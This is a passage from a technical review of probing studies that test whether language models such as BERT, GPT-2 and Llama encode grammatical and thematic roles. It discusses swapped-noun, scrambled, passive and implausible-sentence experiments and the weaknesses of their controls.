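p(a) + 1 − p(b) + 1 − p(a) + p(b) = 2

so their average is exactly 1/2. If the rule gives plain answers instead of probabilities, p is always 0 or 1, and the rule gets two of the four right. Over N pairs it gets 2N of 4N, or 50%. A rule that scores 90% on the original sentences must score 10% on the swapped ones.

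This holds for any rule of this kind, including a list of every noun's usual role. Hewitt and Liang's concern about memorisation is therefore much weaker here. An MLP may well have memorised that "chef" is a subject, but any gain from this on one half of the test is cancelled by an equal loss on the other.

Knowing the other words in the sentence doesn't help either. Let B be the sentence's bag of words, meaning its words without their order. The swap leaves B unchanged, so p(a, B) is the same in both sentences and cancels just as p(a) did. A rule based only on a and B can take into account that chefs chop onions, but it must still give "chef" the same role in both sentences.

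The argument about B works for BERT, which uses the whole sentence, but not for GPT-2, which uses only the words so far. When GPT-2 reaches "onion" in "The chef chopped the onion", the words before it include a verb and another noun. In "The onion chopped the chef", the only word before "onion" is "The". These are different bags of words, so a probe that ignored word order could still use the rule that a noun with a verb somewhere before it is usually an object. So for GPT-2, the swap controls for the identity of the noun but not fully for the words around it.

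### Experiment 2: swapped sentences

The probes from Experiment 1 had been trained on ordinary sentences. In the higher layers, they classified nouns with high accuracy in both the original and the swapped sentences. When a noun moved from object to subject, the average probability the probes assigned to its being a subject rose clearly, even though the sentence contained the same words. For BERT, this rules out both word identity and the bag of words as the full explanation.

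The probes' accuracy is harder to determine because the paper plots average probability by layer and gives no table of accuracies. An average of 0.8 could mean that the probe gives the correct role a probability of about 0.8 for every noun, or that it gives the correct role a probability of 1 for four-fifths of the nouns and 0 for the rest. The models tested were small versions of BERT and GPT-2, from 2018 and 2019, so the curves give little indication of how heavily later models depend on the words.

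Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023), in *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, tested 486 of these sentences and their swapped versions. They converted BERT's vectors into scores on 65 features of meaning, such as "Human" and "Body", that people had rated for a list of words. A simple classifier used these scores to identify a noun's grammatical role with 80% accuracy in the original sentences and 73% in the swapped ones. A rule that gave each word a fixed role and scored 80% on the originals would score only 20% after the swap.

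The 73% calls for some caution because Chronis and colleagues don't make clear whether they refitted the classifier on swapped sentences. If they did, it could have learned the word clue in reverse, with things as subjects and people as objects. The 50% limit applies only when one rule is tested on both halves of the pairs, not when each half has its own rule.

Chronis and colleagues also found that BERT seemed to represent the same noun as more animate when it was a subject than when it was an object. "Head" would get higher scores on features of living things in "a head stuck her chambermaid around the corner" than in the original, where the chambermaid sticks her head around the corner. They cite a 2006 experiment that found a similar effect in people, who rated the "rom" in "The rom mecked the zarg" as more animate because it was the subject. So word order changes how BERT represents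 the noun's meaning, and a grammatical role probe may be detecting that change as well as, or instead of, a separate representation of the role.

The features still reflect the word's usual role, though. A classifier could identify from a word's features whether the word came from an original or a swapped sentence, with 70% accuracy for subjects and 71% for objects.

### Scrambling words by up to two places

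English subjects tend to come early in a sentence and objects late, so a probe could do well on swapped sentences by detecting roughly where a noun is. BERT and GPT-2 receive each word's position as part of their input. To test this, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained and tested new probes on sentences whose words they had scrambled, moving none more than two places. "The chef chopped the onion" might become "chopped The chef onion the". A noun from the beginning of a long sentence is still near the beginning, so a probe that needed only rough position should still work.

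The probes still did well on prototypical nouns, because the words were still there, but they did no better than chance on non-prototypical nouns. Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that the result of Experiment 2 depends on finer details of word order, not just rough position.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the baseline for these nouns should be far below chance (50%). The static probe always gets them wrong, so a probe that used only the words should get most of them wrong too. A score near 50% suggests that something in the scrambled sentences still pointed to the correct role and roughly balanced the misleading word. Rough position is an obvious candidate. The control shows that position can't outweigh the word clue, but it may still contribute.

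In short clauses, the scramble can also reverse the order of the nouns, which it is supposed to preserve. Two nouns three places apart switch order if each moves two places toward the other, as in "The chopped onion chef the". The models may also handle scrambled text badly for other reasons. *Local Structure Matters Most* (2021) found that performance on language tasks depends strongly on how much local structure a scramble preserves, and this scramble mainly disrupts local structure.

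### The noun before the verb

A probe could also pass the swap test with a simpler rule, treating the noun before the verb as the subject and the noun after it as the object. This is nearly always correct in English active clauses, and it works for "The onion chopped the chef". The scrambling control can't exclude this rule, because moving words by one or two places breaks it too. In "chopped The chef onion the", for example, both nouns come after the verb. Probes trained on scrambled text would therefore fail as they did even if the original probes had relied on this rule.

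A probe may need little information to identify a subject. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its vector for "onion" in "The onion chopped the chef" can't reflect the verb. A probe that labels this noun a subject can only be using the fact that no verb has come yet.

The rule is less trivial in longer sentences. Many treebank sentences have several verbs, and a noun can follow one and precede another. The model then has to work out which verb the noun belongs with, which is part of syntax. It remains untested whether the later layers encode the role itself or only the noun's position relative to its verb.

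*Deep Subjecthood* reports that probes trained on one language and tested on another were right 83% of the time on average. In Hindi and Basque, two of the languages in the study, both nouns normally come before the verb, so a rule that picks the noun before the verb would not separate subjects from objects. But animacy is a clue in every language, and it could account for much of the probes' accuracy.

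A better test needs sentences in which a noun's position doesn't reveal its role. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) uses English passives for this. Greek doesn't need the passive, because case endings mark the roles and the subject can follow the verb, as in "saw Anna the dog" for "Anna saw the dog". In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) built pairs of such sentences for three Greek models with about eight billion parameters. However, their probes predicted a clause's word order, not which noun was the subject.

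Another option is to put both nouns before the verb. In *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024) compared "which customer the waitress served" with "which waitress the customer served". Waitresses serve customers, so a model that tracks the roles should find "served" less surprising in the first phrase. The smallest GPT-2, the same size that Papadimitriou and colleagues probed, showed no such difference over 120 pairs. This is compatible with the probing results, since a model might encode the roles without using them to predict a verb. But it suggests that the probes' success on swapped sentences may not extend far beyond simple clauses.

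Lee and colleagues also object that automatic swaps don't control for the nouns' animacy and frequency, so the probes' success might come from properties of the words. This objection is too strong for the BERT result, because no fixed property of a noun can give the right answer both before and after the swap. Animacy could still make the two roles easier to separate in some pairs than in others. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by writing sentences in which the subject and object are both people.

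### The case against invented and random words

Papadimitriou and colleagues object to Jabberwocky sentences and random real words because such unlikely combinations are out-of-distribution for the model. If a probe fails on "The carpet forgave the ladder", the model may not encode the roles, or it may just process unfamiliar word combinations badly. Swapped sentences keep words that someone has used together, and Papadimitriou and colleagues describe their examples as in-distribution.

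The other designs try to remove the influence of word meaning, while the swap keeps it and sets it against sentence structure. This makes some results easier to interpret. It is hard to tell why a probe does badly on invented words, but if it labels the chef as the subject of "The onion chopped the chef", its answer follows word meaning. A change in that answer from one layer to the next shows where sentence structure starts to outweigh word meaning.

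The description "in-distribution" best fits the natural sentences of Experiment 1, such as "The umbrella protected the man", because people wrote them without help from a program. It less obviously fits "A hand raises her girl".

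## Reversed roles in active and passive sentences: the 2025 test of who did what to whom

Two people can usually swap roles in a sentence without making it absurd, unlike a chef and an onion. For example, a lawyer could save an author or be saved by one. In *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026) used such sentences to test whether models represent who acted on whom when the grammar also changes. They found little sign of this in the activations of four models but a clear sign in BERT's attention, the mechanism that passes information between words. Their paper is the journal version of the 2025 preprint *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, with a revised analysis and somewhat different numbers.

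### Subject and agent

Subject and object are grammatical roles, which describe a noun's place in the clause. Thematic roles describe its part in the event. The agent acts, and the patient is whoever or whatever the agent acts on. In an active sentence the subject is normally the agent, but a passive separates the two:

| Sentence | Lawyer | Author |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author | Subject, agent | Object, patient |
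| The author was saved by the lawyer | Follows "by", agent | Subject, patient |
| The author saved the lawyer | Object, patient | Subject, agent |

The author is the subject of both the second and third sentences, but does the saving only in the third. A probe could therefore label every subject correctly and still fail to identify who saved whom.

Linguists have no strict definition of agent and patient, but Rissman and Majid's review *Thematic roles* (2019) finds that people distinguish the two across languages and from infancy.

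### Sentences that work both ways

A sentence is reversible if either noun could plausibly be the agent. *The Neurofunctional Correlates of Morphosyntactic and Thematic Impairments in Aphasia* contrasts a boy eating an apple, where general knowledge settles the roles, with a man hugging a woman, where only the grammar does. A word's usual role is little help to a probe with either reversible or swapped sentences, but people might write both versions of a reversible sentence, unlike a swapped one.

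Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) had already built probing data this way in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*. Their program generated sentences from a small vocabulary of people, such as professors and students, and verbs that could take any of them in either role. A classifier received a noun, a verb and a single vector for the whole sentence, and had to decide whether the noun was the agent of the verb. They kept some combinations of noun and verb out of the training data so that the classifier couldn't succeed by memorising them. They also tested sentence vectors made by averaging word vectors. These contain no information about word order, so a score above chance would have shown that the words alone gave clues to the answer.

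### Experiment 1: which sentences have similar vectors

Denning and colleagues wrote 94 active sentences like "The lawyer saved the author" and made four variants of each. They ran the sentences through BERT, the smallest GPT-2, and two larger models, Llama 2 (seven billion parameters) and Persimmon (eight billion).

They needed one vector per sentence. For BERT they took the vector of a special marker at the start of the input. For the other three, which are autoregressive, they took the vector of the final full stop, the one position that can reflect the whole sentence. They compared vectors by cosine similarity:

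cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

This is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Each number in a vector belongs to one hidden unit of the model. A few units with very large values could dominate the result, so Denning and colleagues first rescaled every unit using its average and spread over a large sample of English.

If roles mattered most, the passive should be closer to the original than the sentence with reversed roles. In all four models, the reversed sentence was closer. This held for an estimated 95% to 100% of the sentence sets in BERT and 77% to 91% in Llama 2, with the other two in between. The table ranks all four variants by their similarity to the original in the last layer, and the order was the same in every model. The last column is a calculation that Denning and colleagues don't make. It gives the cosine similarity one gets just by counting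 how often each word occurs:

| Variant of "The lawyer saved the author" | Roles | Grammar | Rank in the models | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | Reversed | Same | 1 | 1.00 |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Same | Different | 2 | 0.88 |
| The attorney rescued the writer | Same | Same | 3 | 0.57 |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | Reversed | Different | 4 | 0.50 |

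People's ratings, by contrast, followed the roles. Denning and colleagues had 117 participants rate the similarity of pairs of sentences from 1 (completely different) to 100 (identical), without telling them to look for roles. The participants rated the passive as more similar to the original than the reversed sentence was, and about as similar as the version with synonyms. They rated the reversed sentence about as low as the last sentence in the table, which differs from the original in words, grammar and roles.

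The word counts give the same ranking as the models, so the result may reflect shared vocabulary more than syntax. Denning and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, which is that only the passive adds "was" and "by". They reply that two small words shouldn't have so much influence on a system that captures roles robustly.

Cosine similarity can show how prominent the roles are, but not whether they are present at all. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) compared different vectors for the same sentence. In Electra, a relative of BERT, the vector of the start marker was almost at right angles to the average of the word vectors, so their cosine similarity was close to zero. Yet a system trained to recover phrase structure from one of these vectors also worked on the other.

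### Experiment 2: twelve ways to give someone milk

The second experiment tested for something weaker, that a layer contains the roles somewhere even if other information outweighs them. Denning and colleagues used verbs like "give", which involve a giver, a recipient and a thing given, and counted the recipient as the patient. They put each event into 12 structures, active and passive. Eight of these are clefts, which single out one participant with "It was …". With the roles also reversed in every structure, 50 such sets came to 1,200 sentences. In these examples the man is always the agent:

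| Sentence | First person mentioned | Contains "by" |
|---|---|---|
| The man gave the woman the milk | Man | No |
| It was the milk that the man gave to the woman | Man | No |
| It was the woman who the man gave the milk to | Woman | No |
| The woman was given the milk by the man | Woman | Yes |
| It was the milk that was given to the woman by the man | Woman | Yes |

Denning and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to tell whether two sentences from the same set had the same roles or reversed ones. Its input was the element-wise absolute difference between the two sentence vectors. They trained it on ten of the 12 structures and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible test pairs. A classifier that had learned only the peculiarities of the training structures should fail on new ones.

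### The shortcut with "by"

The variety of structures is meant to block a shortcut. If the data held only plain actives and passives, a classifier could get every pair right using some units that encode the order of the nouns and others that encode whether the sentence contains "by", even if no unit encoded who the agent was. When the nouns come in opposite orders, the roles are the same if exactly one sentence has "by" and reversed if neither does.

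"It was the woman who the man gave the milk to" breaks this rule, because the woman comes first, there is no "by", and the man is still the agent. Denning and colleagues say that no trick of this kind works for the whole set, which is true only because of this one structure. In the other 11 structures, the agent comes before the recipient if there is no "by" and after it if there is. The rule would be right on 55 of the 66 test combinations and wrong on the 11 that include the exception, for an average of 83%, which is higher than any layer or attention head scored in the study.

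Using a linear classifier gives better protection. No weighted sum of the inputs can express "opposite orders and one 'by', or the same order and both or neither", so a linear classifier could follow the rule only if the model had already combined the two clues. The rule would also show in the scores, because it gets every case right on most combinations and every case wrong on the rest.

### Little in the hidden units

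Accuracy from the hidden units was mostly below 60%, though often significantly above the 50% expected from guessing. The best result came from layer 5 of GPT-2, with a 95% confidence interval of 63.6% to 73.8%. The preprint, which used signed differences, reported an interval of 59.4% to 66.7%.

Even that result varied widely depending on which two structures were held out. Accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, and it was at chance or below on 36% of the combinations. Denning and colleagues suspect overfitting. A rule like the shortcut, which works on some structures and fails on others, would also produce much the same spread.

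Accuracy rose when they trained the classifier on all 12 structures and held out one set of words at a time, but they trusted this version less because the classifier may have memorised the sentence templates. Similarity scores fell as the sentences' grammar diverged, whether or not the roles matched. Same-role pairs were more similar than different-role pairs only in GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, and only when the two sentences differed in a single grammatical feature.

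Removing the minus signs could itself hide the roles. Take a model with just two units, and let r stand for the roles (+1 or −1) and s for the structure (+1 or −1). The first unit holds r + s and the second holds r − s. A probe that adds the two units gets 2r, which gives the roles perfectly. Now compare two sentences:

| What differs between the sentences | Change in unit 1 | Change in unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
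| Only the roles | 2 | 2 |
| Only the structure | 2 | 2 |

The classifier receives the same input in both cases and can't separate them, even though a simpler probe could find the roles. Real models have hundreds or thousands of units, and roles could well be spread across them in this way. Denning and colleagues also tried putting the two vectors side by side, with similar or weaker results, so the missing signs may not fully explain the failure. Still, some part of the activations may encode roles even when this test fails to detect them.

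### One attention head in BERT

The clearest evidence for roles came from attention. Each layer of BERT has 12 attention heads. For each word, a head computes weights that determine how much the word's next vector draws on each word in the sentence. Denning and colleagues collected the weights in both directions between the agent, the patient, the verb and the thing given, except those between the verb and the thing given. They trained the same kind of classifier on the resulting ten weights per sentence. They could do this only for BERT, because attention in the other models never extends to later words.

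Several of BERT's 144 heads scored well, and head 5 in layer 11 reached 79%. Its accuracy was 80.1% for pairs that shared all three main grammatical features and 78.4% for pairs that shared none. The shortcut can't easily explain such a small difference. In this head, the verb and the thing given both attended more to the agent than to the patient in most of the structures, whichever noun was the subject.

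Denning and colleagues think one version of the idea that BERT works out the roles in its attention and then loses them is unlikely. In this version, BERT uses the roles only to fill in missing words, the task it was trained on, and they then blend into the rest of the representation. Knowing who acted helps with that task, for example in choosing between "served" and "tipped" in "the waiter … the patron". But if the roles blended in this way, they argue, sentences with the same roles should still end up with more similar vectors.

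But some of the gap between 79% and the scores below 60% probably arose because the attention classifier had an easier task. It received ten numbers per sentence, each already matched to a particular pair of words. The classifier for BERT's hidden units received 768 numbers from a single position, with nothing to indicate which of them concerned the man or the woman.

Denning and colleagues compare these scores with a human figure of 70.3%, the share of participants who rated same-role pairs as more similar than reversed ones when the sentences differed in one or two grammatical features. The human figure is somewhat uncertain. The 2024 conference version of *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* gave 56.9%, based on a single group of participants who saw only 12 of the 50 sentence sets because of a coding error. The later figure includes a second group. The tasks also differed,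 since participants rated overall similarity while the classifier was trained to detect matching roles. So the head's 79% doesn't show that BERT is better than people at identifying who did what.

### Why the swapped nouns gave a different answer

In 2022, probes on the later layers of BERT and GPT-2 correctly identified nouns' new roles when the subject and object were swapped. Denning and colleagues cite this result as evidence that activations robustly encode grammatical roles. Their own experiments tested thematic roles. The 2022 swapped sentences were active, so the subject was usually also the agent, and a probe could succeed by detecting either. A model that represented subjects but not agents would pass the swap test but fail to identify agents in passive sentences.

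The 2022 probes also differed in using the noun's own vector, which only has to record that the word is a subject. One direction in the activations could do that for every noun in English. A vector for the whole sentence has to record which noun has which role, and "the lawyer is the agent" may lie in a different direction from "the author is the agent". Denning and colleagues raise a similar possibility for verbs, that a model distinguishes pullers from the pulled and rescuers from the rescued without any general category of agent. Their classifier used the same weights for all 50 sets, so it would have missed roles encoded in either way.

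They got similar results with an average over all the words and with BERT's vector for the verb, but left other single words to future work. Results from Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, suggest that testing those words would be worthwhile. They trained small models on Wikipedia, froze everything except the static embeddings, and then trained a linear layer to pick out the words that answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" The largest model had an F1 score of 44.7, against 26.1 for the same network with random weights in its frozen parts. The sentences came from natural text, though, so word clues may account for some of the difference.

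The two tests also required different kinds of transfer. The 2022 probes were trained on ordinary active sentences and tested on active sentences with two nouns exchanged. The 2026 classifiers were trained on ten structures and tested on two they had never seen. Most of the structures were clefts, on which accuracy tended to be lower. A more direct comparison would be to train a noun-level probe on active sentences and apply it to reversible passives, such as "The author was saved by the lawyer". If the probe gave the author the label it gives the subject of an active sentence, it would be tracking grammatical roles, and if it gave the lawyer that label, it would be tracking agents.

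### What the study leaves open

Denning and colleagues note that cosine similarity and linear classifiers could miss roles that a model encodes non-linearly. They doubt this explanation because other studies have found many complex concepts, including the plausibility of events, encoded linearly.

Denning and colleagues also restricted the study to base models, which are trained only to predict words. They left out chatbots, which are trained further on human preferences, because they wanted to know what word prediction alone can teach. Increasing model size from about 110 million to eight billion parameters didn't help, but they allow that much larger models, other designs or other training data might.

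Reversible sentences have their own drawback. They lack the clues that ordinary text usually gives about who is likely to do what, and models may represent roles strongly only when those clues are present. Lee and colleagues found that models can distinguish verbs that suit the roles of the preceding nouns from verbs that don't, although none showed the same pattern as people.

*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), which tested models' behaviour without a probe, also found that they had trouble with passives. People and models had to generalise an invented verb, "blorked", and the researchers chose the nouns so that guessing its meaning would help little. People were about as accurate on passive sentences as on active ones, while the models were reliably less accurate on the passives.

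## Measuring how much implausible words matter: three kinds of study on larger models

The experiments that replaced words or swapped nouns used BERT, GPT-2 and other models that are small by current standards. Three kinds of later study include larger models, with up to 671 billion parameters, and examine how much it matters whether a sentence's words make sense together. The first sorts the words of ordinary text by how predictable they are. The second trains probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences and checks whether implausible words mislead them. The third averages over many sentences so that their individual meanings cancel out.

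All three kinds of study find that implausible words matter little. This doesn't overturn the older results, because the words in the newer tasks usually gave less information about the answer.

### Surprisal

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is to a language model. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the word:

I(word) = −log p(word | the words before it)

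Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. After "The chef chopped the", "ladder" has a high surprisal and "onion" a low one. Perplexity, which Arps and colleagues used for their random-word sentences, is the exponential of a sentence's average surprisal, calculated with natural logarithms.

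A dependency probe that relied on familiar combinations of words should have trouble linking words in surprising combinations. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested this with the structural probe and with the Polar Probe, an extension that also predicts each link's label and direction. They trained both probes on 11,827 sentences from the English Web Treebank, using layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They broke down the accuracy on individual links by the surprisal of the two words, the distance between them, and depth (how far the head is from the root of the tree).

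Surprisal made little or no difference to accuracy. Accuracy fell clearly with distance and depth, and at a depth of ten the trained probes did about as well as distances between the raw activations. Diego-Simón and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from these features whether the Polar Probe would find a given link. Distance and depth helped the classifier most, and surprisal had a weaker and less consistent influence.

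Diego-Simón and colleagues also generated 80,000 sentences from a small vocabulary to vary distance and depth systematically. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words between subject and verb was enough to lower accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the Polar Probe tended to link "moves" to "cat" as well as to "mouse", and wrong answers outnumbered right ones. The words in these sentences make sense together, so implausibility can't explain the errors. The researchers suggest that the probes are biased because most links in their training data join neighbouring words.

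In sentences with one prepositional phrase, accuracy did depend slightly on surprisal, rising when the verb was more surprising and falling when the subject was. Such opposite effects could partly cancel out in natural text, which mixes many kinds of links.

### Unlikely words in sensible sentences

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that probes should generalise better to nonsensical sentences than to sentences with long or deep links. They didn't test any nonsensical sentences, and surprising words in natural text are a poor substitute.

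Surprisal doesn't distinguish rare words from words that don't fit the sentence. In "The chef chopped the celeriac", the last word is improbable mainly because it is rare, and a probe that uses associations between cooking words can still link it to "chopped". In "The chef chopped the ladder", the last word might be just as improbable, but that association is missing.

It also depends only on the words that come before. "Chef" is fairly surprising as the second word of a sentence, since almost any noun could follow "The". Yet it is an ideal subject for "chopped". Many of the surprising words in a treebank must be ordinary subjects of this kind.

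A surprising word in natural text usually has sensible neighbours. In "The chef chopped the ladder", only "ladder" is out of place, so the probe can still use the familiar pair "chef" and "chopped" and has only a few places left to attach "ladder". In "The carpet forgave the ladder", no pair of content words is familiar.

The result does show that an improbable word alone does little harm to these probes. Testing whether they use familiar word pairs would require measuring how strongly the two linked words predict each other, then comparing links of the same length.

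### Selectional restrictions

Other studies use sentences that really are implausible. Many verbs limit what their subject or object can be. For example, the object of "drink" must be a liquid, and the subject of "forgive" is normally a person. These limits are called selectional restrictions, and "The carpet forgave the ladder" violates one.

Researchers disagree about whether this is an error of meaning or of grammar. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) classes violations of selectional restrictions as semantic anomalies, in contrast to syntactic ones such as "can chopping". *BLiMP* (2019) is a benchmark of English sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. In two of its 67 sets, the only fault in the "ungrammatical" sentence is an inanimate subject where the verb needs an animate one. Olsen and Padó used sentences from these two sets as examples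 of strange meaning. Two sets hardly affect an average over 67, but they show that a grammaticality score can partly reflect plausibility.

The program that generated *BLiMP* generally respects selectional restrictions. It occasionally produces odd sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but then both sentences in the pair are equally odd.

### A probe made from two averages

*Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) probed 25 autoregressive models from the GPT-2, Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen3 families, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. It represented each sentence by the last layer's vector for its final punctuation mark.

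Their mass-mean probe is about as simple as a probe can be. Write μ₁ for the average vector of the grammatical sentences and μ₀ for that of the ungrammatical ones. The probe is the difference between them:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

The probe labels a sentence with vector x as grammatical if θ · x is greater than zero. Li and Kim first centre the vectors by subtracting an average, so that zero is a sensible boundary. They usually fit the probe on 1,600 sentences and compare it with probes fitted on shuffled labels. A probe counts as successful only if it is significantly more accurate than the shuffled-label probes, by at least five percentage points.

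In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tested the effect of plausibility with SCaMP, a benchmark they built in two versions with the same sentence structures but different words. One pair contrasts "The book on the chair is blue" with the ungrammatical "The book was on the chair is blue". In the implausible version, every sentence, grammatical or not, violates a selectional restriction.

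Li and Kim fitted probes on plausible sentences and tested them on both versions. They reasoned that a probe that detected general oddness would do badly on the implausible version, where all the sentences are odd. But accuracy was only 1.06 points lower there on average, ranging by model from a gain of 0.57 points to a loss of 4.34. Probes that succeeded on a plausible set also succeeded on the matching implausible set 90.2% of the time.

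McCoy and Griffiths had already found a similar gap without using a probe. They trained small recurrent networks on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children, then checked which sentence in each pair the networks gave a higher probability. Excluding sentences that test recursion, the standard network's accuracy was 73.2% on the plausible version and 71.2% on the implausible one. A second network, first trained on artificial languages, scored 73.3% and 72.1%.

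### What one point is worth

Li and Kim's probes lost little accuracy on implausible sentences partly because their accuracy was low to begin with. In the five models with the strongest results, the successful English probes averaged 66.6%, where guessing would score 50%. Many probes didn't succeed. In a separate experiment that fitted probes on one *BLiMP* set and tested them on another, 55.9% of probes succeeded on average. A probe already at chance on plausible sentences can't do much worse on implausible ones, so including it makes the average loss smaller.

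If the success rate was the same on SCaMP and the failed probes lost nothing, the working probes lost about two points. That is still a modest loss, roughly an eighth of a 16.6-point lead over chance.

Centring could also hide an effect of plausibility. Suppose the probe's direction responds to both properties, so that a sentence scores 2 for being grammatical and 3 for being plausible:

| | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | Average |
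|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Implausible | 2 | 0 | 1 |

With a fixed boundary at 4, the probe is always right on plausible sentences, but it calls every implausible sentence ungrammatical and scores 50%. Centring each row on its own average changes the scores to +1 and −1 in both rows. The probe is then always right, so its accuracy doesn't drop on implausible sentences, even though plausibility affects its uncentred scores more than grammar does. Li and Kim average over vectors "that refer to the same token", which for a full stop could mean the vectors from one set of sentences or from all of them.

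Two of their other experiments depend less on this detail. In one, they fitted the probe on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that relying on probability would give the wrong answer. No model lost more than 3.19 points. In the other, they computed directions for 26 contrasts other than grammaticality, such as whether a statement is true or an event possible, and removed from θ whatever it shared with them. The probes worked about as well as before, but they could no longer detect grammaticality when the directions removed came from other grammaticality sets. So the probe's direction overlaps somewhat with other kinds of acceptability, but the probe doesn't need that overlap to detect grammaticality.

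### A probe trained on damaged text

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* whether a grammaticality probe would predict plausibility poorly, as it should if it responds only to grammar.

They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper text and books as grammatical examples. They made ungrammatical examples by inserting up to five random words, deleting up to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. One result was "What his , Nelly?" They then trained a linear classifier on the vector of each sentence's last token and used held-out data of the same kind to choose the best layer. The six models are from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families and have between one and nine billion parameters.

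The baseline was string probability, the average log probability the model assigns to a sentence's tokens. String probability works better for comparing two similar sentences than for judging one alone. For example, "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but the error is common, so the sentence is more likely to occur than many grammatical sentences about unusual things. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) argues that probability can reveal grammaticality if the two sentences express the same message, however improbable that message is.

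Wang and colleagues therefore used two scores. One is the percentage of pairs in which the grammatical sentence scores higher. The other is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, where 0.5 is guessing. These are 95% confidence intervals for the models with about the largest and smallest advantage for the probe:

| Test | Gemma-2-9B, string probability | Gemma-2-9B, probe | OLMo-3-7B, string probability | OLMo-3-7B, probe |
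|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BLiMP*, pairs correct | 75% | 88% | 79–80% | 80–81% |
| *BLiMP*, AUC | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.71–0.72 |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.62–0.65 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.74–0.76 |
| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.49–0.54 | 0.67–0.71 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.55–0.60 |

CoLA and SyntaxGym are two other collections of acceptable and unacceptable English sentences. The probe beat string probability on all three benchmarks, though it wasn't trained on the kinds of errors they contain. Its lead was much larger when the sentences didn't come in pairs.

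The order was reversed for plausibility, where the probe did substantially worse than string probability at picking the plausible sentence. Wang and colleagues tested this on three sets of sentence pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but only one is plausible. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) describes two of them. The larger swaps subject and object, so that "The teacher bought the laptop" becomes "The laptop bought the teacher". The other changes the object, from "The actor won the award" to "The actor won the battle".

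This is informative because the probe could have learned about plausibility from its training data. For example, "She bursts into tears fringe and walks away" contains both a grammatical error and a word that makes no sense there. A probe that had mainly learned to detect out-of-place words should have been good at spotting "battle".

But string probability is a demanding baseline for plausibility, so a probe can fall well short of it and still score far above chance. The distance from chance would show how much the probe responds to meaning, and Wang and colleagues plot these scores without discussing that distance. The line between grammar and meaning is also hard to draw here. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) notes that swapping a person and a thing often violates the verb's selectional restrictions. This test treats "The laptop bought the teacher" as grammatical, while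 *BLiMP* counts the same kind of fault as a grammatical error.

Li and Kim show that their probe can usually detect grammatical errors about as well in implausible sentences as in plausible ones. Wang and colleagues show that implausibility affects their probe much less than it affects the model's own probabilities.

### Averaging out the words

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) tried to remove the meaning of a sentence's words from a model's activations instead of changing the words. They used DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

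They used chatbots to generate about 2,000 sensible English sentences of six to ten words, in 96 part-of-speech patterns. "We must carefully observe the rules" and "She will kindly assist the newcomers" have the same pattern: pronoun, modal verb, adverb, verb, determiner, plural noun. They average the vectors of many sentences with the same pattern and call the result a syntax centroid, S. Averaging preserves what the sentences have in common and tends to cancel out their differences.

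Averaging only partly cancels the differences between sentences. If those differences are independent, averaging n sentences shrinks them to 1/√n of their usual size. That leaves 45% with five sentences, the minimum per pattern, and 21% with 22, about the average number.

To remove the syntax centroid from a sentence's vector X, Acevedo and colleagues subtract the part of X that points in the direction of S:

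X⊥S = X − (X · S / |S|²) S

If X = (3, 4) and S = (2, 0), then X · S is 6 and |S|² is 4, so the part to subtract is 1.5 × (2, 0) = (3, 0). This leaves (0, 4), which is at right angles to S. Li and Kim used the same operation to remove other properties from their probe's direction.

To isolate meaning, Acevedo and colleagues translated each sentence into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish and averaged the vectors of the six translations. The average is a semantic centroid, T, which should keep the meaning and lose most of the grammar of any one language. They removed T in the same way.

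### Removing syntax and removing meaning

Acevedo and colleagues first measured the effect on similarity. They paired each sentence with an unrelated one of the same pattern and checked whether close neighbours had partners that were also close neighbours. A score of 1 means the nearest neighbours match, and 0 means there is no relation. When they kept the tokens in order, the score was above 0.7 in every layer before they removed anything. They did the same with paraphrases to measure similarity in meaning, which was low in the early layers and highest in the middle ones.

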